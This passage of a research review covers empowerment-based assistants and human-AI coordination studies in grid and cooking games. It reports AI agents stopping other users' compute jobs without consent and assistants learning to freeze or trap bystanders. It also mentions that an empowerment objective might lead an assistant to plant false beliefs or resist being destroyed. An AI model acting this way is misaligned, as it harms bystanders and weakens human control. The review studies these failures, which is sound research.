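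For example, a person in an open room steps north, south, east or west with equal probability. Each move leads to a different cell, so the second term is zero and the empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If boxes block two of the moves, the person stays put half the time and reaches each open cell a quarter of the time, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, the person always stays put and the empowerment is 0.

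Empowerment depends on how much a person's own choices affect where they end up, not just on how many places they might end up. If an assistant carried the person to one of the four cells at random, they could still end up in any of them, but their empowerment would be 0 because their choice would make no difference.

The original definition uses the highest value that any way of choosing actions could produce. With two moves blocked, that maximum is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, reached when the person stays put a third of the time, so that the three outcomes are equally likely. *Effective empowerment* instead uses how often the person actually takes each action, which is how the 1.5 bits above was calculated. It is easier to estimate because it needs only examples of the person's behaviour.

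### Freeing someone who is boxed in

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of help on a small grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The person heads straight for a goal that the assistant cannot see, and the assistant can move blocks into free neighbouring cells. To score a situation, the assistant simulates 1,000 possible futures, counts the distinct arrangements of person and blocks that result, and takes the logarithm of that count.

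The rival assistant infers the goal from the person's steps. Du and colleagues gave it three lists of candidate goals and ran 100 trials from each starting position, with random goals. A trial failed if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps. The average step counts exclude failed trials.

| Assistant | From a corner | From the centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct** | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
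| **Infers the goal from two wrong candidates** | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| **Infers the goal from all cells** | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| **Increases empowerment** | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| **Knows the goal** | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

The goal-inferring assistant failed when it put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so the assistant left the block there. A real person would probably point or complain.

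The empowering assistant never failed in these trials, but the person needed almost twice as many steps from the centre with it as with the assistant that had a short, correct list of possible goals. Inferring the goal therefore seems better when the possible goals are few and known. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods, since an assistant that switched to empowerment when the person got stuck would move the block off the goal.

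Du and colleagues also recruited 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a program that could not see the landing site. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so they trained the program with a bonus based on how widely ten random simulated flights spread out. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with this program and 17% with a version trained without the bonus. The bonus taught the program to slow and steady the craft. But when the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the program overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering.

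### Estimating empowerment without simulating every future

Simulating futures becomes impractical as the number of objects grows. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore trained neural networks to estimate effective empowerment from experience. One network predicts later states from the current state and the person's action, and another makes the same prediction without the person's action. Both learn by picking out the state that really followed from a set of alternatives. The assistant's reward is the difference between their scores, which estimates

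log [ P(s⁺ | s, x) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

where s is the current state, x is the person's action and s⁺ is a later state.

Suppose a cook turns left and later ends up in the pantry. If the probability of ending up there was 0.6 after turning left but 0.3 on average over all the cook's possible moves, the ratio is 2 and the reward is 1 bit. If the assistant had locked the cook in the pantry, both probabilities would be 1 and the reward would be 0.

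The old and new methods performed about equally well on Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method did much better, and the old one did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

Myers and colleagues also used the cooking game, with a cloned human model as the cook. Their assistant scored 91.3 in Cramped Room, compared with 69.3 for a random assistant and 5.1 for the older method. It beat the random assistant by less in Asymmetric Advantages (72.0 against 59.4) and on the ring (8.4 against 6.0). In one game on the ring, it waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then followed the cook's lead and added another. A second pot was nearly full, and filling that one would probably have produced a soup sooner.

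These tests involved no real people, but a later test of an assistant for programmers did. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to complete predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Of 18 participants, 78% said they would rather use it than a model without this training whose suggestions had a length limit. The trained model's suggestions averaged 44 characters, compared with 82 for the other model, so some participants may have preferred it just because its suggestions were shorter.

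### More options than the person wants

People often give up options on purpose. A cook who serves a soup can no longer use the onions in it for anything else. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that only tried to keep the family's options open might discourage them from having the child.

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, greater effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for people's average reward. But they assume that people's goals are spread evenly over every possible state of the world. That may not hold in a kitchen, where a cook may care a lot about whether the soup is ready and not at all about which way each spoon points.

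Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how maximising empowerment can go wrong when nobody cares about most of the possible outcomes. In their example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. An assistant can either give them seven useless switches and block the way to every goal, or disable the switches and open the way to all four goals. With the switches, the person can flip one or none at each step, so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences and their empowerment is 9 bits. If the assistant opens the way to the goals instead, the person can reach one of the four at one of three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 outcomes and only 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switches.

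Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring which goals a person could reach. For each possible goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, reduced for any delay. With the settings Heitzig and Potham recommend, the person's power is

log₂ Σ C(g)²

where the sum runs over all the goals. The switches add nothing because they don't help with any goal.

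This measure also allows for human error. Someone who can reliably get any of four dishes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If a menu of 40 dishes is so confusing that they get the dish they want only 20% of the time, the sum is 40 × 0.2² = 1.6 and their power is log₂ 1.6 ≈ 0.68 bits. An assistant using this measure would offer the four-dish menu, while one that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many dishes as it could.

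The disadvantage is that the designer again needs a list of possible goals, although the assistant does not have to guess which one the person has. If the list leaves out something people care about, the assistant has no reason to protect it. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the list from general data on what people want. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show how well such a list would work.

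### Adding a third person

All these assistants help one person in an otherwise empty space. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an early exception, a robot that moves through a crowd and is rewarded for the empowerment of the people around it. According to the paper, a robot rewarded for its own empowerment would try to push people away.

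Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study what happens to a bystander when the assistant's reward depends only on the user. They define *bystander disempowerment* as

D = J_B(reference) − J_B(trained)

J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over the game, with later steps counting for less. D is J_B with a reference assistant, which acts at random in the experiments, minus J_B with the trained assistant in the same situation. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is greater than zero. For example, if the bystander has 1.5 bits at each step with the random assistant and 0.9 with the trained one, they lose 0.6 bits per step.

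The result depends on which assistant the trained one is compared with. An assistant that acts at random may push a box out of the bystander's way by accident. If the trained assistant leaves the box where it is, it can count as disempowering the bystander even though it has done nothing to them.

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about actions that increase the user's present and future empowerment and reduce the bystander's, as narrowing a passage can do. If the trained assistant chooses these actions more often than the reference does, and the resulting losses outweigh the bystander's other gains, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. For instance, ten extra actions that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.5 bits outweigh gains of 3 bits. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses, and it cannot be used to predict how often an assistant will learn to choose such actions.

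### Four levels of capability on a small grid

Yang and colleagues built a set of 5 × 5 test grids, called Disempower-Grid, to find out how often this happens. Some cells contain walls or boxes. The user and the bystander are programs that plan a path to their goals and cannot move boxes. Each earns a point for reaching a goal, which then reappears somewhere else. A game lasts 50 steps.

The researchers compared assistants at four levels of capability. The first two kinds have a body and can move only the boxes next to them. One can only push boxes, and the other can also pull them. The other two kinds have no body and can move any box on the grid. The most capable kind can also freeze the bystander for three steps.

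The researchers trained each kind of assistant with two objectives. One rewards the assistant for the user's empowerment over the next three steps. The other, which they call goal inference, rewards it for helping the user reach their goal. Despite the name, the assistant trained with this objective receives the user's goal as part of its input, according to the paper's appendix, so wrong guesses about the goal cannot explain its effect on the bystander.

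A program generated 100 layouts for each level. It was designed to start the user boxed in and to keep the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the assistant has an obvious job to do. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander. (The caption of the original table has "user" where the text means the bystander.)

| Assistant's capability | Trained for the user's empowerment | Trained for the user's goal |
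|---|---|---|
| **Has a body, pushes boxes** | 43% | 49% |
| **Has a body, pushes and pulls boxes** | 56% | 61% |
| **No body, moves any box** | 31% | 58% |
| **No body, moves any box and can freeze the bystander** | 27% | 96% |

Disempowerment was common, but the rates are hard to interpret. The definition counts any loss, however small. If an assistant's effect on the bystander were due to chance, it would be negative in about half the layouts, so rates close to 50% may mean only that the assistant is no more careful of the bystander than a random one. The 96% is too high for this explanation, and the 27% and 31% suggest that the bystander usually did no worse with those assistants than with a random one.

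The choice of objective made a highly significant difference for assistants without a body, but no significant difference for those with one. Both figures in each pair come from the same layouts, so the cramped space alone cannot explain the results.

Greater capability sometimes reduced harm to the bystander. Among assistants trained for empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant had no body and could move any box. An assistant without a body cannot block anyone's path, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it is also less likely to harm the bystander because it has more ways to help the user.

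### How the bystander loses options

Yang and colleagues then examined games from the layouts with the most disempowerment, one for each level of capability, so these cases are worse than typical.

The push-only assistant moved boxes towards the bystander's goal. It couldn't pull them back, so it stood on the goal for the rest of the game while the bystander kept trying to reach it. This happened only with the assistant trained for the user's empowerment. An assistant trained for the user's goal has less reason to stop somewhere that doesn't help the user reach that goal.

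The assistant that could also pull boxes moved them away from the edges of the grid to make a narrow gap, then stood in it. It did not know where the bystander wanted to go, and it stayed in the gap until the user started moving that way. The results varied a lot between training runs, so the assistant probably does not learn this habit every time.

In the layout for the assistant that could move any box, the bystander started trapped in a corner. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had no reason to free the bystander and left the boxes alone. The bystander lost more with the assistant trained for the user's goal than with the other one, which values the user's access to the whole grid, including that corner. Leaving the bystander trapped would not count as disempowerment if the baseline is an assistant that does nothing. It is a failing only if an assistant has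 a duty to help bystanders as well as to avoid harming them.

The most capable assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think an assistant trained for the user's goal learns to do this because the bystander's unpredictable movements can interfere with the user's progress, and freezing the bystander prevents that.

The assistant trained for empowerment has less to gain from freezing the bystander because its reward is calculated as if the bystander moved at random. For each move the user could make, the program simulates three-step futures under this assumption and records where the user ends up. The assistant's restraint therefore comes from the way the reward is calculated, not from concern for the bystander. If the program predicted the bystander's real movements, freezing the bystander might become worthwhile.

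The comparison with a random assistant may also hide some freezing. An assistant that picks at random from all its available actions will sometimes freeze the bystander, so a trained assistant can do so occasionally and still do no worse than the random one. This may partly explain why the rate for the empowering assistant did not rise when freezing became possible. The same effect makes the 96% for the other assistant more striking.

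The simulated user and bystander never adapt to the assistant. A real bystander might regain options by taking another route, asking the assistant to move or pushing the box away, or might give up and leave. A single box can also close off a large part of a 25-cell grid. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often an assistant would disempower someone in a real home. The study does show that an assistant can learn to trap or freeze a bystander without being trained to do harm, when its reward leaves that person out.

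### Weighing the user against the bystander

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried rewarding the equally weighted sum of the two on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant trained only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. Training for the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The bystander's reward also rose significantly, but the user's fell.

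The user's loss is not necessarily a fault, since some of the user's earlier gain came at the bystander's expense. But someone who buys a household robot may expect it to put them ahead of their guests. A designer could multiply the bystander's empowerment by a weight λ below 1. Suppose that closing an aisle gives the user 0.5 bits and takes 1 bit from the bystander. The assistant keeps the aisle open only if λ is above 0.5. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer to the question of whom the assistant should favour. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know which actions each of them can take.

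Equal weights can still leave one person with nothing, because a large enough gain for the user makes up for any loss to the bystander. Heitzig and Potham's objective limits such trades. If Iₕ is the power of person h in bits, the total is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ Iₕ)

where the sum runs over everyone present and ξ sets how strongly the objective protects the person with the least power. The table compares two choices, using invented numbers and ξ = 1.

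| | User's power | Bystander's power | Plain sum | Heitzig and Potham's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave the aisle open** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| **Close the aisle** | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | −0.12 |

The plain sum is higher with the aisle closed, but Heitzig and Potham's total is higher with it open. They prove that, with ξ = 1, no gain for one person who starts with 1 bit can make up for taking another person's only bit. With ξ = 2, even gains for three such people are not enough.

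This protects bystanders well, but it treats the user like everyone else, so a user who wants some priority would have to get it another way. Heitzig and Potham also expect some less welcome behaviour. For example, the assistant might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate, or it might prevent people from destroying it so that they don't lose its help.

Similar conflicts arise outside small grids when several people have their own assistants. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had language-model agents manage jobs for 4 to 16 researchers who shared an overnight computing budget too small for all the jobs. Each agent served one researcher, so the others were bystanders to its decisions. On average, agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped other researchers' jobs without agreement or notice 3.9 to 7.1 times per trial. Those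 based on Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and those based on Claude Opus 5 never did. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged whether there had been agreement or notice, so the counts may contain errors.

The group usually completed more valuable work in trials with such interference than in trials of the same scenario without it, so judging by total score alone would favor overriding people. But a single agent that served everyone did better than separate agents that could message each other, achieving 64% of the best possible value versus 30% with Opus 5, and 32% versus 12% with Sonnet 5. A shared assistant has no bystanders among the people it serves, although it still has to decide whose jobs to drop.

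## Varying the kitchen as well as the partner, 2025–2026

An assistant can get in someone's way simply because it has not learned what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Carroll and colleagues had left open whether their self-play agents did badly with people for this reason rather than because they lacked a human model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested this idea by varying the situations and kitchens that agents train in, without using human data.

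### Plates on the counters

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) describe playing with the agents from the 2019 experiment through a public web page. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, the agents stopped making progress when the person left plates on several counters. They stood in corners or kept putting an onion down and picking it up again, although they could still reach everything they needed. The agents trained with a human model had this problem too, perhaps because the people whose games the model copied rarely left plates lying around.

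An agent that stalls like this lacks experience, but two agents can also fail because they follow different conventions. Gessler and colleagues show the difference with a game. The first player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, an odd-numbered one for one animal and an even-numbered one for the other. The second player sees only the bulb and must guess the animal. The players don't need to agree on a button, because the second player can always identify the animal by whether the bulb's number is odd or even.

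Ten pairs trained by self-play guessed perfectly together but failed when the researchers swapped partners, because each second player had seen only the bulbs for its own partner's favourite button. A second player that had practised with a partner that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner. On the ring, by contrast, a clockwise agent and an anticlockwise agent may both be able to cook from any position and still collide.

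To find out which problem matters more in the cooking game, Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents in each kitchen. At ten points during training, they paired the agents with each other, recorded the games and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then kept practising with copies of itself, but started its games from these saved situations. It therefore learned to continue from situations that other agents got into, without training with those agents. The table compares agents trained this way with ordinary self-play agents.

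| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Saved situations: self-play | Saved situations: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The first two kitchens had no gap between self-play and cross-play. The new starting situations closed 87% of the gap in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% on the ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failures came from a lack of experience and that the cooking game is therefore a poor test of coordination with strangers.

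That seems right for Forced Coordination, but the ring, where the players most obviously have to agree on a direction, still has a gap of 71 points. The saved situations also came from the agents that later served as test partners, so each agent being tested had practised with the kind of trouble those partners would cause. People might cause other kinds, and none took part in these tests.

### A game that experience alone cannot solve

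Gessler and colleagues then redesigned the game so that the players have to communicate. Each player can see only nearby squares, there are several recipes, and a sign that shows the current recipe may be visible to only one of them. There are three new types of kitchen:

- In the first, the player who sees the sign can press a button that shows the recipe to the other player, at a small cost.
- In the second, there is no button, but both players learn whether each delivery was correct. They have to agree on signals during the game, for example by working out what it means when a partner puts a certain ingredient on the counter.
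- In the third, there is neither a button nor feedback, so one player has to show the recipe by starting to cook it.

Self-play agents scored well with copies of themselves by inventing private signals. In the simpler kitchen with a button, they averaged 154 in self-play but −55 in cross-play, because they kept delivering the wrong soup and losing points. Extra starting situations raised the cross-play score only to −17. Fictitious co-play averaged 46, still far below 154. Where players had to agree on signals during the game, no method averaged more than 23 in cross-play. Extra experience helped most in the simpler kitchen where one player demonstrates the recipe, raising the score from 36 to 112.

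So a lack of experience explains much of the trouble in the original game, but wider experience does not enable an agent to interpret a stranger's signals. Household tasks probably involve both problems, since a cook may leave plates in odd places and also have information about dinner that the assistant lacks.

### One agent and very many kitchens

Jha and colleagues ran the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. In *cross-environment cooperation*, an agent trains only with copies of itself, but in a new kitchen each time. It maximises

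J(A) = E[ J(A, A; m) ]

where m is the kitchen and the average runs over all the kitchens that a program can generate.

The program keeps the walls of one of the five original kitchens and removes everything else. It puts an onion dispenser, a plate dispenser, a pot and a serving counter where the cooks can reach them, adds a second set wherever there is room, and places the cooks at random. Half the time, it also turns the kitchen by 90 degrees. The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens, and it discards any with the same equipment layout as a test kitchen.

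Training in varied kitchens can help prepare an agent for new partners, partly because many conventions stop working well when the kitchen changes. Suppose one way round a counter takes 4 steps and the other takes 12, and clockwise is shorter in half the kitchens. An agent that always goes clockwise averages 8 steps, and one that takes the shorter way averages 4. Training therefore favours taking the shorter way, and an agent trained separately will probably learn to do the same. But if both ways take 8 steps, neither is shorter, and two agents can still form different habits.

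Jha and colleagues first tried the method in a small game where two players have to stand on different green squares. Agents that always practised with the squares in the same place learned fixed plans, such as one player going up and the other down, and failed with new partners. Agents trained with fictitious co-play learned to respond to the partner but failed when the squares moved. An agent trained with random positions scored 0.931 with new partners on an arrangement it had never seen. The maximum score is 1, and a player that responded perfectly would score 0.955.

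When the researchers added a second pair of squares that also earned the reward, the score of agents trained on varied positions fell to 0.404 with new partners, still above the 0.251 for fictitious co-play. With more good solutions available, varying the positions no longer led separately trained agents to compatible choices.

In the cooking game's five original kitchens, the agent scored higher in cross-play than agents trained on those kitchens. On 100 generated kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen by fictitious co-play scored zero. So did agents trained by E3T, a 2023 self-play method in which the partner sometimes acts at random and a separate network predicts its actions. Jha and colleagues think these agents had learned routines such as going to the third square from the left, rather than how to make soup. The new kitchens all have familiar walls, so the test does not show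 that the agent could cope with a completely new floor plan.

Eighty people then played with the agents, half on the ring and half in Counter Circuit. The agent trained on many kitchens scored significantly higher with people than fictitious co-play (p < .001), though it had never trained in either kitchen. E3T, which had trained in both, scored higher still. But participants rated the agent trained on many kitchens better than E3T, and found it the least frustrating and the best at adapting to them. This agent also collided with them least often. A version of it with some extra training in the test kitchen had significantly better ratings than E3T (p < .01).

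Jha and colleagues noticed that their agent tended to move out of people's way even when this lowered the score, and that adapting to someone with an inefficient plan lowers it too. An agent that does less will also bump into people less, so the collision count is more convincing alongside the ratings than alone.

### Blocking situations instead of changing the kitchen

Changing the kitchen requires a program that can generate new ones, and such a program may not exist for other tasks. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, keep the kitchen as it is and make practice partners avoid certain situations. For example, a cook who loses points for being near the top corner has to find another way to deliver the soup. Blocking different situations therefore produces partners with different routes and habits.

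For each practice game, the program picks a blocked state b, or several, from situations that came up earlier. The partner's reward becomes

r′ = r − α Σ 1 / (d(s′, b) + ε)

where r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the next state, d measures how different two states are and α sets the size of the penalty. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The partner receives the blocked states as part of its input and learns to cook well while keeping away from them. Meanwhile, the assistant trains for the ordinary reward, half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners. It isn't told which states its partner is avoiding.

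The cooks can't avoid some states, such as holding a plate, without ruining the task. The program therefore estimates how much reward they would lose if it blocked a state, and gradually shifts toward choosing states with small losses. By the end of training, the chance of choosing a state is proportional to exp(−ΔV), where ΔV is the loss. If blocking a corner reduces the reward by 1 point and blocking the plates reduces it by 5, the program starts by choosing the two equally often and ends up choosing the corner 98% of the time.

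In cross-play on the ring, the method averaged 316, compared with 175 for the best of the other methods. In Counter Circuit, it averaged 168, but only 38 when Kang and colleagues removed the partners with blocked states. The remaining partners still made random mistakes, a feature borrowed from E3T, so random mistakes alone prepared the agent poorly for independently trained partners. It needed to train with partners that did the job competently in a different way.

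The 175 on the ring came from cross-environment cooperation. Kang and colleagues list only five base kitchens in their settings for that method, so it is unclear how closely their version matches the original. They also tuned their own method separately for each kitchen, while cross-environment cooperation trains one agent for all of them.

Forty people then played 35 one-minute games each, one for every combination of seven agents and five kitchens, without knowing which agent they had. The state-blocking agent scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants rated it highest for how well they worked together. Games with it averaged 2.9 deliveries across the kitchens, compared with 2.6 for E3T and 1.2 for ordinary self-play. It also picked up items that people passed to it 2.2 times per game, compared with 0.6 times for the self-play agent.

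Collisions per delivery reasonably measures how much interference people put up with for each soup, but it can fall just because the pair serves more soups. A pair that collided six times in a game would have 5 collisions per delivery if it served 1.2 soups and about 2 if it served 2.9. So the agent's lead on this measure may come partly from faster cooking. The team ratings suggest that people noticed a real difference, whatever its source.

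### Varying both at once

Jha and colleagues had also tried to combine varied kitchens with varied partners by adding E3T's random partner to their own method. The average cross-play score on the original kitchens dropped from 130.5 to 28.2. After the same amount of training, the combined agent had reached only half the reward of the agent trained with their method alone, so they suspect that it needed a larger network and more training time.

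Zhang and colleagues found a combination that works, which they call *cross-environment co-play*. Training has two stages:

1. Several agents each train by self-play across generated kitchens, as in cross-environment cooperation. The program keeps six of them, with versions from early, middle and late in their training.
2. The program freezes these partners and trains a new agent, the *cooperator*, with a random partner in a random kitchen each time.

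This approach applies fictitious co-play to many kitchens. The partners differ in habits as well as skill, because training across kitchens does not remove every convention. On the ring, for example, some partners made their trips clockwise and others anticlockwise. In Counter Circuit, when standing just below a pot with an onion, some preferred to put the onion in and others to walk on to the left.

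The cooperator has a second task, predicting what the kitchen will look like one step later. Its network has a memory that sums up the game so far in a list of numbers, z. From z and the cooperator's own action y, it gives a probability for the next state s′, and training minimises the average of

L = −log p(s′ | z, y)

The full objective is the average score over kitchens and partners minus λL, where λ sets how much the predictions count. Suppose the partner is standing at a pot with an onion in hand. To predict that the pot will contain one more onion, the network has to predict that the partner will put it in. Its memory therefore has to hold information about the partner as well as the kitchen. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, cross-play scores clearly fell.

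The memory also came to reflect the partner's skill. A simple classifier could predict from z whether an artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. It could not predict this from the memory of an agent that had trained only with copies of itself. For human partners, the classifier's estimates loosely matched their self-reported experience with the game.

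The cooperator used this information. In one situation on the ring, it held an onion while the nearest pot contained one onion and the upper pot two. With a skilled partner, it usually filled the nearest pot, apparently because it could count on the partner to bring another. With a beginner, it tended to walk to the upper pot and finish that soup itself. Zhang and colleagues caution that the memory captures a partner's general skill, not its next action.

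### Meeting at the same place

The clearest evidence that partners matter as well as kitchens comes from a small foraging game. Two players move on a grid with two goals and earn a reward only while both are at the same goal. Zhang and colleagues tested each method with familiar and new partners, and with the goals in familiar and new places.

Every method worked with familiar partners in familiar places. Ordinary self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. Cross-environment cooperation handled new places well with a familiar partner, but it did worse there with a new partner, earning about half as much as cross-environment co-play.

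Here the players have to pick the same goal, and moving the goals does not settle which one. Agents that practise only with their own copies can adopt any rule that works wherever the goals are, such as always meeting at the goal further left. A partner with a different rule goes to the other goal. In the green-square game with one pair of squares, by contrast, a player could take whichever square the other left free.

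### Seventy-three people and six agents

In the cooking game, cross-environment co-play had the highest average cross-play score on the five original kitchens, none of which it had trained on, and on 100 generated ones. It also scored highest with human proxies. Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people and assigned each to one of two kitchens, the ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. The agents were cross-environment co-play, cross-environment cooperation, fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE.

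Teams with the co-play agent scored significantly higher than teams with any of the other five. After each game, participants also rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way" on a five-point scale. They rated the co-play agent as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the other agents. In Jha and colleagues' study, by contrast, the agent people liked best had not scored highest.

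The study does not show which part of the method helped people. Cross-environment cooperation lacks both the varied partners and the prediction task, and Zhang and colleagues tested removing the prediction task only with artificial partners. They left out state blocking and also E3T, which had scored higher than cross-environment cooperation in the earlier study.

The partners were not unusually varied. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each set acted in the same situation, with zero meaning that they all acted alike. The co-play partners averaged 0.30, about the same as those of fictitious co-play (0.31) and well below those of CoMeDi (0.43). The cooperator's lead therefore probably came from practising with its partners in many kitchens, from the prediction task or from both.

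### Was the human model necessary?

The later experiments make variety a more likely explanation of the 2019 result than Carroll and colleagues expected. Agents can now work well with people in this game without any human data, and even self-play can produce a good partner if the kitchen keeps changing during training. So the 2019 result is no longer good evidence that developers need a model of human behavior.

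E3T comes closest to the comparison missing in 2019, which is training with a partner that is as random as a human model but does not resemble a person. In Kang and colleagues' study, pairs with E3T delivered more than twice as many soups as pairs with ordinary self-play. Randomness may not explain the whole difference, because E3T also predicts its partner's actions. But the result makes it more plausible that part of the 2019 gain came from the human model's mistakes rather than its likeness to people.

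The other part of the 2019 conclusion, that an agent fails when it expects its partner to behave like itself, has held up better. Cross-environment cooperation lost half its potential score in the foraging game for this reason, and adding starting situations still left a large gap on the ring. In 2023, Sarkar and colleagues concluded that knowing human-like conventions and covering more situations had both helped their agent.

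Nobody yet knows how much of the original gain came from each source. The three new studies with people show that variety can work without human data, but none included an agent known to have trained with human recordings, so they can't show whether human data would add anything. Liang and colleagues found that human data beat varied artificial partners, but they did not compare it with training across kitchens.

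A direct test would need four agents. Two would train with artificial partners, one in a single kitchen and the other in many, and two would train with a human model under the same two conditions. All four would need the same network, amount of training and prediction task, and would then play with the same people. The difficult part would be building a human model for many kitchens, because the recordings that Carroll and colleagues released cover only five.

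## Measuring cooperation and interference beyond the score, 2021–2026

Most studies with the cooking game compare assistants mainly by how many soups the pair delivers, but in many kitchens one capable player can do nearly all the work. In Counter Circuit, for example, an assistant could deliver six soups while the person stands in a corner, and the pair would earn the same 120 points as two cooks who shared the work.

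Liang and colleagues point out that people can also hide an assistant's faults by doing the job themselves, so they asked their 80 participants to rate the assistants as well. In their more complex kitchen, an assistant trained with GAMMA's model of human players scored no higher than one trained with an ordinary cloned model, but participants rated it more favourably.

### Counting who helps whom

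Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measure how often one player's action makes the other's possible. They describe each action in STRIPS, a notation for planning programs that dates from 1971. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. Suppose an assistant passes an onion over a counter:

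| Step | Action | Preconditions | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Assistant takes an onion from the dispenser | Assistant's hands are empty | Assistant holds the onion |
| **2** | Assistant puts it on the counter | Assistant holds the onion, counter is empty | Onion is on the counter |
| **5** | Person picks it up | Onion is on the counter, person's hands are empty | Person holds the onion |
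| **9** | Person puts it in the pot | Person holds the onion, pot has room | Onion is in the pot |

The program counts an *interdependence* when one player's action makes something true that the other player's later action needs:

add(giver's action) ⊆ pre(receiver's action)

Here "add" is the set of facts that become true, and "pre" is the set of preconditions. The pair of steps 2 and 5 meets this condition. The pair of steps 1 and 2 does not count, because the assistant performed both.

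An interdependence is *constructive* if the object ends up in a delivered soup and the players did not just pass it back and forth. If the person put the onion back on the counter and the assistant picked it up again, the program would count two interdependences, neither constructive.

The measure counts help but not obstruction. An assistant that blocked the person's way to the onion dispenser and handed them every onion would get a high count. Stepping aside at the right moment would not add to its count.

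### Few handovers, whatever the score

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot study, to play with four kinds of agent. The table shows the average score and number of constructive interdependences in two kitchens. It also shows how often the agents ignored an offer, meaning an action by the person that could have helped the agent, such as putting an onion on a counter.

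| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COLE** | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| **MEP** | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| **Hidden-utility self-play** | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| **Fictitious co-play** | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

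The correlation between the score and the number of constructive interdependences was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. The high correlation in Forced Coordination is not surprising, because three onions and a plate have to cross the counter for each soup. If a soup is worth the usual 20 points, every agent there averaged almost exactly four constructive interdependences per soup. In Counter Circuit, where handovers are optional, every agent averaged fewer than one.

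Some of the ignored offers may not have been offers, since a person might put an onion down just to free their hands. So the researchers also paired the agents with a scripted partner in Counter Circuit that kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook. COLE ignored 89% of these offers and MEP 76%. The other two ignored all of them and delivered no soup. Those two agents could have cooked alone, so the onions on the counters may have disrupted their play, as stray plates did for the agents in Gessler and colleagues' games.

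Participants viewed the agents more favorably than these counts would suggest. In Counter Circuit, they were asked whether their partner responded to their attempts to work together, and their average rating was 3.33 out of 5, significantly above the neutral score of 3. Biswas and colleagues conclude that ratings alone cannot show whether a team cooperates. But participants may have valued things the counts leave out, such as an agent that made way for them. The significance test also treats the 169 answers as independent, although each person answered several times, after different games.

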